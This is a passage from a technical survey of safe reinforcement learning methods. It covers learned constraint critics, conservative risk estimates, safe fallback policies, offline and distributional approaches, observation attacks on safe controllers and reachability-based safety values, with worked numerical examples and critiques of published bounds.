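Before training, Thananjeyan and colleagues give the agent recorded transitions that include constraint violations, such as running into walls in a maze. The recordings need not show the task being done well, and a person can supervise their collection. The critic and the recovery policy both learn from this data first and continue to learn during the task.

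Recovery RL's trade-off between task successes and violations was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method's in six simulated domains, and 3 times better on a physical surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. This measure combines both outcomes, so it does not show how many violations remained.

The method is vulnerable because it uses the same estimate, $D$, to decide when to intervene and to choose the recovery action. If $D$ is too low for a dangerous action, the recovery policy never takes over. When it does take over, it looks for the action with the lowest $D$, which again tends to select underestimates. Thananjeyan and colleagues state that the mechanism protects the agent if the critic is correct and the recovery policy does reduce the risk.

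### Overestimating risk on purpose

Bharadhwaj and colleagues try to make the critic's errors fall on the safe side. Their method, CSC (conservative safety critics), needs no practice task and no safe controller. The agent receives only a signal that it has failed. They add a term to the critic's training loss:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{buffer}}\big[D(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[D(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(D(s,a) - y_D\big)^2\Big]$$

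The second part is the usual squared TD error. Minimising the first part lowers $D$ for actions in the replay buffer and raises it for actions that the current policy $\pi$ would take. This is conservative Q-learning with the sign reversed, so it overestimates risks where data are scarce instead of underestimating rewards.

In a table, setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows how large the change is. If $b(a \mid s)$ is the share of action $a$ among the stored actions in state $s$, one update gives

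$$D(s,a) = y_D + \alpha\Big(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{b(a \mid s)} - 1\Big)$$

Bharadhwaj and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.5$. This adds 0.5 to the estimated risk of an action that the policy now takes twice as often as it did in the buffer, and subtracts 0.25 if the policy takes the action half as often. The estimate for a single action can therefore be too low, although the average over the policy's own choices never is. For example, an action with a true risk of 0.3 could be given an estimate of 0.05 if the policy now takes it half as often.

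These low estimates matter because of how the agent chooses actions. It draws an action from its policy and checks whether $D(s,a) \le \ell$. If the action fails, the agent draws again, up to 100 times. It takes the passing action with the lowest $D$, or, if none passes, the drawn action with the lowest $D$. An agent that always makes all 100 draws would therefore choose the same action whatever the limit.

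The limit itself changes after each round of training:

$$\ell = (1 - \gamma_c)\,(\chi - \hat P)$$

Here $\chi$ is the permitted probability of failure in an episode and $\hat P$ is the share of episodes that failed in the last round. If $\gamma_c = 0.99$, $\chi = 0.03$ and $\hat P = 0.01$, then $\ell = 0.0002$. A neural network can hardly estimate risks that small accurately, so the fallback probably makes many of the decisions. If the agent failed more often than permitted, $\ell$ is negative, and no valid probability can be that low.

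### Fewer failures, but not none

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC on five simulated tasks, with four runs of each. Two were mazes with traps, two required a robot arm to push a block, and one required a robot to walk. CSC failed up to 50 per cent less often during training than earlier safe-exploration methods, and earned about as much reward or more. Some other methods also reached failure rates near zero, but later in training.

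Failures continued even with $\chi$ set to zero, mostly early in training while the critic was still inaccurate. The average failure rate fell below the permitted level after about 500 episodes. On the walking robot, Bharadhwaj and colleagues started every method from a controller that could already stand. In one maze, adding just 1,000 steps labelled safe or unsafe to the replay buffer reduced failures considerably.

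It is less clear that overestimation caused the improvement. CSC did better than the closest comparison, a critic that uses the disagreement among 20 networks. But Bharadhwaj and colleagues got nearly the same performance with $\alpha$ set to 0.05, 0.5 and 5. If the size of the overestimate were decisive, a hundredfold change in $\alpha$ should have had a noticeable effect. Taking the least risky of up to 100 sampled actions may account for much of the benefit.

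### A bound of 14 on a probability

The theory behind CSC is a bound on the failure probability of each new policy. With high probability,

$$P_{\text{new}} \le \chi + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma_c} + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma_c\, A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma_c)^2}$$

The sampling error $\zeta$ shrinks with more data. $\delta$ limits how far the policy can move in one update, measured by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify the difference between two distributions. The cost advantage of an action is its risk minus the average risk of the old policy's actions in that state. $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. $\Delta$ is the critic's average overestimate of the new policy's cost advantage.

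The experiments used $\gamma_c = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$. Suppose $A_{\max}$ is only 0.01, so that the new policy never changes the risk in any state by more than one percentage point. The last term is then

$$\frac{0.141 \times 0.99 \times 0.01}{0.0001} \approx 14$$

This term is 14, and a probability is at most 1, so the bound gives no information unless the overestimate cancels the term. Cancelling it requires a $\Delta$ of 0.14, which is 14 times the change in risk that $\Delta$ has to cover.

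Nobody knows $A_{\max}$ before the update, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues use its worst possible value, 2. The last term is then 2,800, and the overestimate has to be at least 28. But they cap $D$ at 1, so a cost advantage always lies between −1 and 1 and the overestimate cannot exceed 2. Their settings therefore cannot meet their general condition. Even an overestimate of 2 would be enough only if $\delta$ were about 200 times smaller, which would slow learning a great deal.

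A large overestimate can also prevent any action from passing the test. If $D$ is high everywhere, the agent falls back on the action with the lowest estimate, but the proof covers only actions that passed. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails early in training for this reason. They also prove that total failures grow no faster than the square root of the number of training steps, so four times as much training would at most double the bound. This proof relies on the same cancellation.

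The measured reduction in failures is still real, but the evidence for CSC is experimental and comes from simulations with four runs each.

### Falling back on a policy that is already safe

An agent can avoid early failures if someone gives it a safe policy to fall back on. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use one in a method called SOOPER. The agent keeps count of the discounted cost it has already incurred and takes its own action only if

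$$\sum_{i<t} \gamma_c^i c_i + \gamma_c^t\, \hat D(s_t,a_t) < d_0$$

Here $\hat D$ is a deliberately high estimate of the cost of taking action $a_t$ and then following the safe policy. If the accumulated cost plus the discounted estimate reaches the budget $d_0$, the agent follows the safe policy instead. For example, with a budget of 1 and an accumulated cost of 0.6, the agent may take the action if the discounted estimate is 0.3 but not if it is 0.5.

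Counting past costs solves the two-decision problem from the earlier sections, much as including the remaining budget in the state did. The budget only has to be slightly above 1, because the sum must stay below it.

The high estimate comes from a learned model of the environment. Wendl and colleagues add a penalty to the cost wherever the model is uncertain, so unfamiliar actions get high cost estimates until the agent has more data. They train the agent's own policy inside this model, where an episode ends as soon as the safe policy would have to take over. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the safe policy would earn from that point, so it learns to stay in control only when it can earn more.

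Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, an agent using SOOPER keeps its expected cost within budget in every training episode. The proof assumes that the supplied policy is safe under every model consistent with the initial knowledge, that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable, and that the environment is smooth, with known limits on how fast it can change. In experiments on standard benchmarks and real hardware, with supplied policies that came from recorded data or simulators, SOOPER was safer and performed better than the other methods tested.

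### Learning only from safe behavior

In *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026), the learning agent never chooses actions during data collection. A separate behavior policy gathers all the data and must stay within a set of safe states. It does not have to be good at the task, but it has to be random enough to try different actions.

An engineer has to supply this policy. In a small problem, they can write rules that exclude the unsafe actions in each state. In a larger one, they can train a network to imitate an existing controller. A third option is to use a data set that contains only safe transitions. A network trained to imitate the data may still choose unsafe actions, so Lim and colleagues learn entirely from the recorded transitions instead of letting the network act.

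The data contain no unsafe actions, so an ordinary maximum could pick up inflated guesses about them, as with Kalweit and colleagues' fixed batch. Lim and colleagues replace the maximum with a soft version, weighted by the behavior policy:

$$y = r + \gamma\,\kappa\,\ln \sum_{a} \tilde\pi_b(a \mid s')\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s',a)}{\kappa}\Big)$$

Here $\tilde\pi_b$ is the behavior policy with a little extra probability on every action, which the mathematics requires, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly the target favors the behavior policy. The sum approaches the behavior policy's average value when $\kappa$ is very large, and the ordinary maximum over all actions, including unsafe ones, when $\kappa$ is very small.

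This discourages unsafe actions, whereas a feasible action set would exclude them. Suppose a safe action has probability 0.99 and value 1, and an unsafe action has probability 0.01 but the network wrongly values it at 10. Ignoring reward and discounting, the target is 5.4 at $\kappa = 1$ and 1.14 at $\kappa = 10$. A target restricted to safe actions would be exactly 1.

Lim and colleagues averaged their results over five runs on two small tasks. One of them, FrozenLake, is a 4-by-4 grid with holes. The behavior policy never chose moves into holes and favored moves along the best paths, so its designer already knew the solution. The new method learned faster and more steadily than ordinary Q-learning from the same behavior policy, and both ended up better than that policy.

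In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and a tilt of more than 9 degrees counts as unsafe. The behavior policy imitated a standard feedback controller. With two discrete actions, the new method reached the best possible performance, while most of the alternatives failed or were unstable. It also learned reliably with continuous forces when it had the controller-based policy. But when it had to infer a continuous behavior policy from recordings, it became too cautious and performed poorly, which Lim and colleagues attribute to errors in the imitated policy.

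At most levels of performance, fewer of its episodes exceeded 9 degrees than with the other methods. Some still did, even though the training data was safe. Lim and colleagues also accept that, in practice, the behavior policy may have a small chance of reaching unsafe states. Their guarantee of safe training assumes that this policy is safe, which the learning algorithm does not enforce.

### Prior knowledge in exchange for failures

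| Method | What it needs in advance | Failures it still needs or allows |
|---|---|---|
| Safety layer | 1,000 random episodes per task, and a system that responds within a few steps | Violations in the random episodes, none reported afterwards |
| SQRL | A practice task similar to the real one | Many in practice, then 1% to about 5% in two of the three tasks |
| Recovery RL | Recorded examples of violations | The recorded ones, and some during training |
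| CSC | A failure signal | Early failures, until the critic is accurate |
| SOOPER | A safe policy and a model with reliable uncertainty | Costs within the budget, with high probability |
| Safe-Support Q-learning | A varied behavior policy that stays safe | None in training, if the policy is as safe as assumed |

Methods that need less prior information generally fail more often while learning. CSC starts with almost none, so it has to learn from its own failures. The others move the failures to an earlier stage or rely on someone who already knows how to avoid them. Moving them can help a lot because a fall in a simulator does no damage, but the critic is then only as accurate as the simulator. The failure rates aren't comparable between methods because the tasks differ and each research group defined failure differently.

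Someone also has to choose how much risk to permit. Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted both the limit and the discount factor for each task during practice. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues against positive limits because the amount of violation an agent needs in order to learn varies greatly between tasks, so a limit that should be based on what is safe has to be tuned instead. It argues for a limit of zero where a failure would mean a crash or a broken robot. For an agent without prior knowledge, though, a zero limit can only describe its final policy, because its first failures have already exceeded the limit.

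A supplied policy avoids those first failures only if it is safe, and testing that takes data too. A policy that fails in one episode in 1,000 has a 61 per cent chance of completing 500 test episodes without a failure. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, an engineer would need about 3,000 consecutive episodes without a failure, or a proof based on a trusted model of the system.

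## When the learned cost is wrong (2021 to 2026)

Even if errors in the constraint Q-function $D$ average zero over all actions, they don't over the actions the agent takes, because the unsafe actions that pass the constraint check by mistake are often the ones with the highest expected reward. The high charging currents in the DrQ studies are an example.

### Why the errors do not average out

Suppose a state has one safe action with a low reward and ten risky actions with higher rewards. Each risky action has a true constraint cost of 0.10, and the limit is 0.05. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. A risky action passes if its estimate is at least one standard deviation too low, which has a probability of 15.9 per cent. The probability that at least one of the ten passes is

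$$1 - (1 - 0.159)^{10} \approx 0.82$$

The agent therefore takes a risky action about 82 per cent of the time. The risky actions that pass have an average estimated cost of about 0.024, less than a quarter of their true cost.

A stricter limit helps, but it also rejects more safe actions. Cutting the 82 per cent to 5 would require a limit of −0.028. An action with a true cost of zero and the same estimation error would then pass less than 30 per cent of the time. DrQ's margin from TD errors has the same trade-off. Averaging several estimates is more effective. With five independent estimates per action, the standard deviation falls to 0.022 and the 82 per cent falls to 12. But networks that learn from the same data tend to make similar mistakes, so the real gain is smaller.

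The error also spreads through the update target when $D$ is trained on its own minimum, as in two-phase Q-learning. If the ten risky actions are the only ones available, the lowest estimate averages 0.023, so the target for the action that led there is too low by 0.077. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that actor-critic methods have the same problem. In these methods, a policy network (the actor) chooses actions and learns from the estimates of value networks (the critics). When the policy exceeds its budget, training moves it towards actions with low estimated costs, which include the underestimated ones.

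Gao and colleagues measured the bias in two actor-critic methods by comparing the critics' estimates with average costs over 1,000 episodes. In both methods, the estimates were consistently too low during training. Their method, MICE, stores recent unsafe states and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. On eight simulated navigation and running tasks, MICE exceeded the cost limit less than earlier methods and earned similar or higher rewards.

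Adding the same constant to every cost estimate did not work. Gao and colleagues tried constants of 3, 5 and 15. All three reduced reward, and the agent broke the constraint more often with 5 than with 3. A constant raises the estimates for safe and dangerous states alike, so it doesn't help the agent tell them apart.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compares a learned safety filter with a more reliable one on two navigation tasks, using an actor-critic agent. The agent had no violations with a valid filter that simulates what would happen next. With a filter based on learned values, it had far fewer violations than agents without a filter, but the paper does not report that it had none.

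### Safe actions that the agent never tries again

As in two-phase Q-learning, an agent that overestimates an action's cost cannot correct the estimate while it avoids that action. Noisy estimates make this problem likely over a long training run.

Suppose an action has a true cost of 0.02, the limit is still 0.05, and the estimate again has a standard deviation of 0.05. The action fails the test 27 per cent of the time. If its estimate takes ten independent values during training, the chance that at least one exceeds the limit is 96 per cent. When the estimates are stored in a table, the first such value excludes the action permanently, unless the agent sometimes explores outside its feasible set. Noise in $D$ can therefore keep shrinking the set, even if the estimates are correct on average. With a neural network, the action may return to the set later, because training on similar actions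 can also change its estimate.

Training a critic to overestimate risk, as in the conservative safety critics of 2020, admits fewer dangerous actions but excludes more safe ones.

### High costs for unfamiliar actions in stored data

An agent that learns only from stored data cannot correct either error by trying the action. In *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) therefore treat unfamiliar actions as unsafe. Despite its name, their algorithm is an actor-critic method for continuous actions.

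The simpler alternative combines an ordinary cost critic with a limit on how far the policy may depart from the data. This limit can conflict with keeping costs low. If half the data come from an unsafe policy, a policy that stays close to the data will copy some unsafe behavior. Removing the unsafe half prevents this but also removes the transitions with the highest rewards.

Constraints Penalized Q-learning has three steps. The first trains $D$ with an extra term in its loss:

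$$\min_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(D(s,a) - y_D)^2\big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \nu}\big[D(s,a)\big]$$

Here $\nu$ produces unfamiliar actions, and the second term raises their estimated costs. To find such actions, the agent samples from its policy and passes each action through a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct the actions in the data. An action with an unusual compressed form counts as unfamiliar. The weight $\alpha$ stops growing once the average estimated cost of these actions reaches 1.5 times the limit.

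The second step changes the update target for reward:

$$y_Q = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[\mathbf{1}[D(s',a') \le \ell]\; Q(s',a')\big]$$

If an action fails the test, the target counts its value as zero. Suppose the policy is equally likely to choose a safe action worth 4 or an unfamiliar one worth 10 that fails the test. If we ignore the immediate reward and discounting, an ordinary target would be 7, while this target is 2. It rises to 4 once the policy stops choosing the unfamiliar action. In the third step, the policy learns to maximise the same filtered value.

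Counting forbidden actions as zero works only if rewards are never negative, which Xu, Zhan and Zhu assume. In a task that gives −1 for every move, a forbidden action valued at zero would look better than any allowed one. Constrained DQN avoids this problem by taking the maximum over allowed actions only.

Xu, Zhan and Zhu first tried training the policy on $Q - \lambda D$, but this did not work well because the inflated costs distorted $D$. The filter is less sensitive to this distortion because it depends only on whether each estimate is above or below the limit. They also prove that a large enough $\alpha$ pushes the costs of unfamiliar actions above the limit. The proof covers only actions that appear in the data at least occasionally, but when actions are continuous, most of those a policy could choose never appear.

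The tests used three simulated robots that had to run while limiting their total joint torque. Each data set had 2 million transitions, half from a safe policy with low rewards and half from an unsafe policy with high rewards. The new method stayed within the budget and earned more reward than two agents that combined a cost critic with a limit on departure from the data. In one of these agents, the multipliers for safety and for closeness to the data kept rising in turn, until they outweighed the reward.

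The new agent sometimes used less than its budget because the detector misclassified familiar actions as unfamiliar and inflated their costs. The task was also easier than avoiding collisions, because the immediate cost was the torque the agent had chosen. The experiments do not separate the effect of the inflated costs from that of the filtered reward target.

*Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still uses learned reward and cost functions to guide learning from stored data. These functions steer a sequence model that generates actions conditioned on desired outcomes. The method outperformed strong alternatives across 38 benchmark tasks and adapted to new cost limits without retraining.

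### Learning a distribution of costs

So far, $D$ has been a single average, which can hide rare but serious outcomes. An action that always costs 0.5 and one that costs 10 in one case out of twenty both have $D = 0.5$. A distributional critic learns the distribution of possible total costs. The agent can then limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over a chosen percentage of outcomes, counted from the worst. For the worst 10 per cent, the CVaR is 0.5 for the first action and 5 for the second.

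This distribution describes how much outcomes vary, not how wrong the critic is. A critic trained on data without collisions may predict zero cost with no variation. Disagreement among several critics is a better sign of missing knowledge, although critics can agree and still be wrong.

Distributional ATACOM is an actor-critic method from Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The original ATACOM uses a known model of the robot to convert each proposed action into one that respects a known constraint. The new version learns the constraint. Its critic predicts the mean $\mu(s)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(s)$ of the future violation from each state, and the constraint for an accepted risk $p$ is

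$$\mu(s) + k_p\,\sigma(s) \le \delta$$

For a normal distribution, $k_p$ is 1.75 at an accepted risk of 10 per cent, 0.80 at 50 per cent and 0.2 at 90 per cent. After each episode, the agent raises the threshold $\delta$ if the measured cost was below the budget and lowers it if the cost was above. It also keeps unsafe transitions in a separate buffer, because a successful agent would otherwise fill its memory with safe transitions and forget how to recognise unsafe ones.

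Günster and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks with 25 training runs each. When a mobile robot had to avoid another robot with a moving arm, the method was safer and more successful than the others. In air hockey, the agent was safer than those trained with other methods that learn their constraints, but it learned more slowly and scored less because it hit the puck cautiously near the edge of the table. When a cart had to move a pole without letting it fall, the method learned faster than the other safe methods and had small constraint violations.

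The distribution may have contributed little to these results. The best settings on the cart and in air hockey used an accepted risk of 90 per cent, at which the agent added only a fifth of a standard deviation to the mean. Günster and colleagues also found that the adaptive threshold could compensate for a high accepted risk.

Their tests of the threshold show that excluding too many actions can hinder learning. In air hockey, a small fixed threshold slowed learning of both the task and the constraint, because the agent explored too little to find the boundary. On the cart, the main experiment used a budget of 40; with budgets of 0.1 and 5, the agent balanced the pole at its starting position and never moved towards the goal.

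### COX-Q: cautious estimates and bounded exploration

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) introduces COX-Q (constrained optimistic exploration Q-learning), which combines distributional critics with a limit on exploration. COX-Q is built on soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier, so it is another actor-critic method for continuous actions and has no list of feasible actions to choose from.

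**Truncated quantile critics.** The agent has five critics for reward and five for cost. Each predicts 25 or 32 quantiles, values that divide the distribution into equally likely parts. The agent pools the quantiles from all five critics and sorts them. It can discard the highest reward values and the lowest cost values to make both estimates more cautious. Suppose two cost critics predict (0, 1, 5) and (0, 2, 4). The average of all six values is 2, and discarding the two zeros raises it to 3.

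Li and colleagues truncated the cost estimates only in the velocity tasks. In the navigation tasks, the policy learned from a cautious CVaR estimate of cost, because costs and large rewards are rare there and discarding too many values can suppress learning.

**The direction of exploration.** The agent shifts its action towards places where the critics disagree and the outcome might be good. If $\mu_T$ is the policy's average action and $\Sigma$ describes its randomness, the average exploratory action is

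$$\mu_E = \mu_T + \eta\,\Sigma\, g$$

where $g$ is the direction and $\eta$ the step length. When the estimated cost is within the limit, $g$ points towards higher optimistic reward, which is the average estimate plus a multiple of the critics' disagreement. When the cost is above the limit, $g$ combines higher reward with lower cost. If the combined direction would still raise the cost or reduce the reward, the agent removes the part responsible.

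Suppose reward rises fastest along (2, 0), cost rises fastest along (1, −1), and both components of the action are equally random. With a multiplier of 0.5, the combined direction is (2, 0) − 0.5 × (1, −1) = (1.5, 0.5). Moving this way raises the cost because the reward term outweighs the cost penalty. Removing the component along (1, −1) leaves (1, 1), which raises the reward without changing the cost.

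**The length of the step.** If $D$ is the estimated average cost and each unit of step length raises it by $m > 0$, the step is

$$\eta^* = \min\Big\{\eta_{\max},\; \frac{\ell - D}{m}\Big\}$$

as long as $D$ is within the limit. If $D$ is already too high, the agent takes no exploratory step in a direction that raises cost, but it can take the full step in one that lowers it. In the velocity and navigation tasks, it also reduces $\eta_{\max}$ when recent costs exceed the budget.

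In navigation, the budget of 10 per episode becomes a limit of about 1 on the discounted $D$. If $D$ is 0.8 and $m$ is 0.05, the agent may take a step of 4, which uses up the remaining 0.2. But if the true cost was already 0.95, the same step raises it to 1.15, above the limit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the rule assumes accurate cost estimates and does not control costs well early in training.

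### What COX-Q achieved

In the velocity tasks, four simulated robots incurred a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. Over ten training runs per robot, COX-Q learned quickly, earned high rewards and kept its training costs near or below the budget. Its test costs soon fell almost to zero. The main text gives a budget of 5 per episode and the appendix gives 25, so it is unclear how strict the test was. An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what they contribute, showed that most of the reward came from the quantile critics. The exploration rule mainly controlled the training cost.

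In five navigation tasks, COX-Q matched or exceeded the other methods' rewards and eventually met its cost budget of 10. But early in training, it underestimated costs and exceeded the budget in training and testing. The exploration rule made almost no difference because the directions for reward and cost conflicted in fewer than 10 per cent of early steps. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimated cost is the main bottleneck when costs are rare.

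The driving tasks were overtaking on a two-lane road, crossing an intersection and turning at a T-junction. Colliding, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side incurred a cost of 10, and the cost budget was only 0.01. The table gives results for the three tasks in that order, with 2,000 test episodes for each. SACLag is soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier, CAL adds cautious cost estimates, and ORAC explores optimistically without bounding the cost.

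| Method | Collisions in testing | Time-outs in testing | Unsafe events in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SACLag | 194 / 33 / 55 | 2 / 0 / 0 | 1570 / 1755 / 1965 |
| CAL | 186 / 23 / 36 | 1 / 1 / 17 | 1544 / 739 / 1675 |
| ORAC | 97 / 18 / 28 | 887 / 12 / 86 | 3215 / 3589 / 3837 |
| COX-Q | 99 / 12 / 21 | 0 / 0 / 5 | 1665 / 1123 / 1794 |

COX-Q collided about as rarely as ORAC and almost never timed out, whereas ORAC often failed to finish overtaking. COX-Q also had at most about half as many unsafe events in training as ORAC. CAL had even fewer in all three scenarios, although it collided more in testing. Li and colleagues trained each method only once on these tasks, so the small differences could be due to chance. COX-Q still collided in 5 per cent of overtaking tests. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulator, where other cars change lanes instantly and without signalling.

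### Disturbed observations

Even with a perfect $D$, an agent can get the wrong cost if it observes the wrong state. For example, if a sensor places an obstacle half a meter too far away, the agent gets the cost for the measured distance instead of the actual one.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, show why agents with a cost budget are especially vulnerable to disturbances. Whenever breaking the constraint would earn more reward, the best policy uses its whole budget, leaving no slack.

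Two attacks on actor-critic agents for continuous control change the observation by at most a fixed distance $\varepsilon$ and leave the real state alone. One searches for the observation that leads the policy to the action with the highest estimated cost. The other searches for the one that leads to the highest estimated reward, so an operator who monitors only reward would see nothing wrong. This second attack also causes violations, because any policy that earns more reward than the best safe policy must exceed the cost budget.

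Liu and colleagues also bound the total cost under attack, but the bound is usually too loose to help. It depends on $L$, which measures how sharply the action probabilities change with the observation. The bound exceeds 20,000 when $L = 1$, the disturbance is 0.05, the discount factor is 0.99, the maximum cost per step is 1 and the chance of entering an unsafe state is at most 10 per cent. The true discounted total cannot exceed 100 in that case. The bound doesn't apply to a greedy agent with discrete actions, because a tiny change in the observation can switch the action, so no finite $L$ exists.

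Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, tested a plain Lagrangian actor-critic agent and one trained to resist disturbances. Each agent controlled a simulated ball or car that had to follow a circle or run within boundaries. The table shows average reward followed by average cost. In the last two columns, an attacker altered each observation, within a fixed distance of the true one, to maximise cost.

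| Task | Plain agent, undisturbed | Plain agent, attacked | TCRL agent, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 808, 7.8 | 904, 76.4 | 754, 15.6 |
| Ball, run | 1132, 4.6 | 1209, 10.6 | 1155, 6.6 |
| Car, circle | 175, 0.2 | 197, 25.6 | 178, 7.6 |
| Car, run | 814, 0 | 882, 282 | 862, 0.7 |

The attack raised both the plain agent's reward and its cost in every task, which is consistent with Liu and colleagues' argument. Random noise had little effect on cost in three of the tasks but raised it from 0 to 54.5 in the fourth, the running car.

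TCRL trains its cost critic on the worst action that a disturbance could cause:

$$y_D = c + \gamma \max_{a' \in \Omega(s')} D(s',a')$$

The set $\Omega(s')$ contains every action the policy might take given an observation within the permitted distance of $s'$. The printed loss function takes a minimum over this set, which would give the best case, but the definition of the worst-case cost uses a maximum. TCRL also restricts patterns in the rewards to make it harder for an attacker to learn from them. Without an attack, its agent had no constraint cost in any task and earned 7 to 17 per cent less reward than the plain agent.

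Xu, Yao and colleagues also designed an attack to lower reward and raise cost, using disturbances that can build up over time. In the ball-running task, it raised the plain agent's cost from 4.6 to 241.5, while the TCRL agent's cost was 1.6. But the simpler cost attack did more damage to TCRL in all four tasks, and in the car-running task the new attack raised TCRL's reward from 760 to 900. TCRL's low cost under the new attack may therefore be partly due to the attack being weak.

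Total cost can also be misleading when a disturbance ends episodes early. An agent with 50 violations in 1,000 steps has a higher total than one that crashes after 20 violations in 100 steps, but its violation rate is 5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the agent that crashes. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the rate per step as well as the total.

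Most evidence on discrete Q-learning concerns reward. Xu, Yao and colleagues cite earlier methods that made deep Q-networks more robust on several Atari games by encouraging similar outputs for similar observations, but those tests had no separate constraint cost.

### Changed dynamics

A change in the environment can make a correct $D$ wrong. Suppose a robot slips 5 per cent of the times it takes an action in training, and each slip leads to a collision with a cost of 1. The action has a $D$-value of 0.05 and just meets a limit of 0.05. If a wet floor doubles the chance of slipping, the action's true expected cost becomes 0.10, but the agent still accepts it because its $D$-value is still 0.05.

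A robust constrained Markov decision process allows for such changes in advance. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) defines it using a set of possible transition probabilities, specified by the designer. The agent maximises its worst-case reward over this set, and each constraint must hold for every one in the set. If the robot might slip up to 10 per cent of the time, the action gets a $D$-value of 0.10 and fails, so the agent also avoids it on a dry floor, where it would have been acceptable.

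The worst case for reward may not be the worst case for cost. A headwind may slow a drone most, while a crosswind is most likely to blow it into a wall. Under this definition, the two worst cases are computed separately, so the agent prepares for both at once, even if they can never occur together.

*Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning* (2025), a different method from DrQ, applies the worst-case idea to Q-learning for reward alone. For continuous actions, it computes the maximum in the update target over a finite grid of actions. If $Q$ changes by at most 5 per unit of action and every action is within 0.02 of a grid point, the grid maximum is at most 0.1 too low. The same grid would slightly overestimate the lowest achievable cost, which is a conservative error.

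Tests with constraints also use actor-critic methods. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) describes one for a cart with two possible actions. The method has separate critics for reward and constraint cost. Each update uses a worst-case target and changes only one of the critics. A disturbance changes the next state after each action.

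Günster and colleagues disturbed the dynamics of their air-hockey arm. Its controller modeled each joint as accelerating exactly as commanded, but the simulator added random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and slowed each joint by $\sigma$ times its speed. As $\sigma$ increased, reward fell considerably while safety stayed about the same. The agent trained in the disturbed simulator, so its cost estimates could adapt to the errors in the controller's model. The experiment doesn't test an agent whose environment changes after training.

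## Learning constraints from margins, rejected actions and demonstrations (2019 to 2026)

In the methods so far, the agent observes an immediate constraint cost at every step and learns to predict its total. Many applications have no such cost defined. They may instead have a sensor that measures the distance to an obstacle, a controller that rejects dangerous commands, recordings of a careful expert, or written rules. An agent can build a feasible action set from any of these, but it has to infer what each one leaves unspecified.

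### The worst moment on a path

In control theory, reachability analysis finds the states from which a system can avoid failure forever. It starts from the clearance $h(s)$, the distance to the nearest violation, which is negative once the system has broken the constraint. The value of a state is the smallest clearance on the path ahead if the agent acts as cautiously as possible. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the recursion for a system without randomness:

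$$W(s) = \min\big\{h(s),\; \max_a W(s'_a)\big\}$$

where $s'_a$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. The full analysis, as set out in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also includes an opponent who chooses the worst disturbances. Pan and colleagues' process-control agent, which predicts the worst future value of each constraint, learns a similar quantity with the sign reversed.

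This recursion makes a poor update target because some wrong values also satisfy it. Suppose a parked robot has a clearance of 1 and never moves. The correct value is 1, but if the estimate starts at −3, the recursion gives min{1, −3} = −3, and the error never goes away. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved this with a discount factor:

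$$W(s) = (1-\gamma_c)\,h(s) + \gamma_c \min\big\{h(s),\; \max_a W(s'_a)\big\}$$

*λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets $\gamma_c$ as the probability that the episode continues. If the episode ends, only the current clearance counts. With $\gamma_c = 0.9$, the robot's estimate rises from −3 to −2.6 after one update, and each update shrinks the remaining error by 10 per cent. The discounted recursion has only one solution, so Q-learning can find it.

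The table compares this value with summed cost on three-step paths. The cost of each step is the depth of the violation, and the episode ends after the third step.

| Clearance at each step | Summed cost | Worst moment | Discounted, $\gamma_c = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 3, −1, 2 | 1 | −1 | −0.6 |
| 3, −1, −1 | 2 | −1 | −0.6 |
| 3, −0.2, 2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.12 |

The safety margin at the worst moment of a path falls as the agent gets closer to an obstacle, so the agent can learn from near misses before it has hit anything. Summed cost is zero on every safe path, so it doesn't distinguish near misses from other safe paths, but it does distinguish one violation from two, which the worst-moment margin does not.

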